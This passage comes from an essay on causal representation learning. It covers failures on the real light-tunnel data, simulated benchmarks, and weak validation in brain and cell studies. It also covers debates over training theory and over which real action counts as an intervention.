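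So only contrastive CRL's failure points clearly to the real mixing function as the cause. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the original simulations for all three methods and consulted some of the original researchers, which makes simple programming errors less likely. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they published corrections that clarify why different inputs give different images and fix a statement about R².

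No CRL method appears to have passed the test since. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on light-tunnel data for a network trained entirely on synthetic causal models. But that network is given the measured variables and finds the graph among them, so this is a success for causal discovery, not CRL.

Much of the testing still uses simulated data. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and three million video frames of simulated scenes, including physics, robots and traffic, along with the true variables and causal relations. The experiments in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) use these scenes because true latent variables are hard to obtain for real data. The scenes look far more complicated than the light tunnel, but they lack its sensor noise.

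### Cells and brains

Researchers most often hope to use CRL in biology, where they are least often able to check its results. In their 2016 study of magnetic brain recordings, Hyvärinen and Morioka judged the learned features partly by how well a linear classifier could use them to tell which kind of stimulus a person was receiving. Good performance on this test doesn't show that the features are the true sources. Linear mixtures of the sources could have done just as well, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing.

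In their 2022 lung cancer study, Squires and colleagues came closer to testing the variables by comparing them with outside knowledge about mutations and survival. But many mixtures of a cell's processes would also be associated with survival, and the dataset was far smaller than those in their simulations of similar cells.

Predicting the effect of a new combination of gene perturbations is a harder test, but the formula of Varici and colleagues can sometimes make this prediction without finding any latent variables. Lee and colleagues suggest their method would suit experiments that perturb several genes at once, but have not tried it on such data. The method would also need perturbations that hold a latent variable constant, which a drug or genetic change that only weakens a process does not do.

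A more direct test would be to hold back a measurement of something the method should find, such as the amount of one protein, and check whether exactly one recovered variable tracks it.

### Should the theory include training?

In their 2025 position paper, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues argue that identifiability theory must move closer to practice. They focus mainly on self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabelled data, and say current theory cannot explain its success. They want theorems that account for how training proceeds, the amount and variety of data, and the solutions a given network or optimiser tends to reach.

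A uniqueness proof describes the solution with the best possible fit, but in two of the experiments the network did not end up with that solution. Training moved the variational autoencoder away from the true solution even though it started there, and the image network in the light tunnel experiment missed an angle that it was able to find.

Gamella and colleagues think the bottleneck is implementation. They write that "the theory in the field is already quite advanced" and call for reliable, reproducible code. They had trouble even finding methods with public, well-documented code. Better engineering might well have helped multiview CRL and CITRIS, which failed on simple simulated images. Whether it would help contrastive CRL is less clear, because that method assumes a noiseless mixture and every real camera adds noise.

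A theory of training could not replace identifiability. If two sets of latent variables fit the data equally well, an algorithm that finds the right one does so because its biases happen to suit that system. The autoencoder's bias toward simple functions was wrong in Buchholz and Schölkopf's example, but it would have been right if the true mixing function had been a rotation. We would still need to explain why real mixing functions should match the biases of our networks.

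### Which action counts as which intervention?

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, raises a problem that would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. A causal model predicts the results of interventions on its variables. To test a prediction, we must decide which real action counts as which intervention, and the test is worthless if we use a careless rule to decide.

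A wrong causal model can survive tests with interventions if the model itself is used to decide what counts as an intervention. Suppose someone believes temperature determines altitude, and we switch on a heater at a mountain weather station. The temperature rises, but the altitude stays the same. Under a natural rule, an action is an intervention on temperature only if it leaves the dependence of altitude on temperature unchanged. In the believer's model, the heater changed this dependence, because the station is now warmer at the same altitude. The believer can therefore classify the heater as an intervention on altitude's mechanism too, and keep the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this kind of rule, every model that fits the data without interventions also passes every test that uses interventions. They also prove that no rule can avoid this circularity and satisfy all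 of a list of natural requirements.

One solution is to decide before the experiment, on grounds independent of the model, that switching on the heater is an intervention on temperature alone, so that the results can contradict a wrong model. This is easy in the light tunnel, because the experimenters know which control they moved. It is much harder when the variables themselves have to be inferred from the data. When Squires and colleagues treated each mutation as an intervention on one latent variable, the algorithm chose both the variables and the targets, so the match between them tested neither.

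CRL's assumptions can be partly tested. Its theorems require the same mixing function in all environments and usually limit how many variables each intervention may change, and data can contradict these requirements taken together. In the linear model of Squires and colleagues, for example, the rank of the change in the inverse covariance matrix can show that an experiment did not have a single target, even when the supposed target is unknown. But the rank cannot distinguish a soft intervention from a perfect one, so the analyst needs to know what the experiment physically did to tell them apart.
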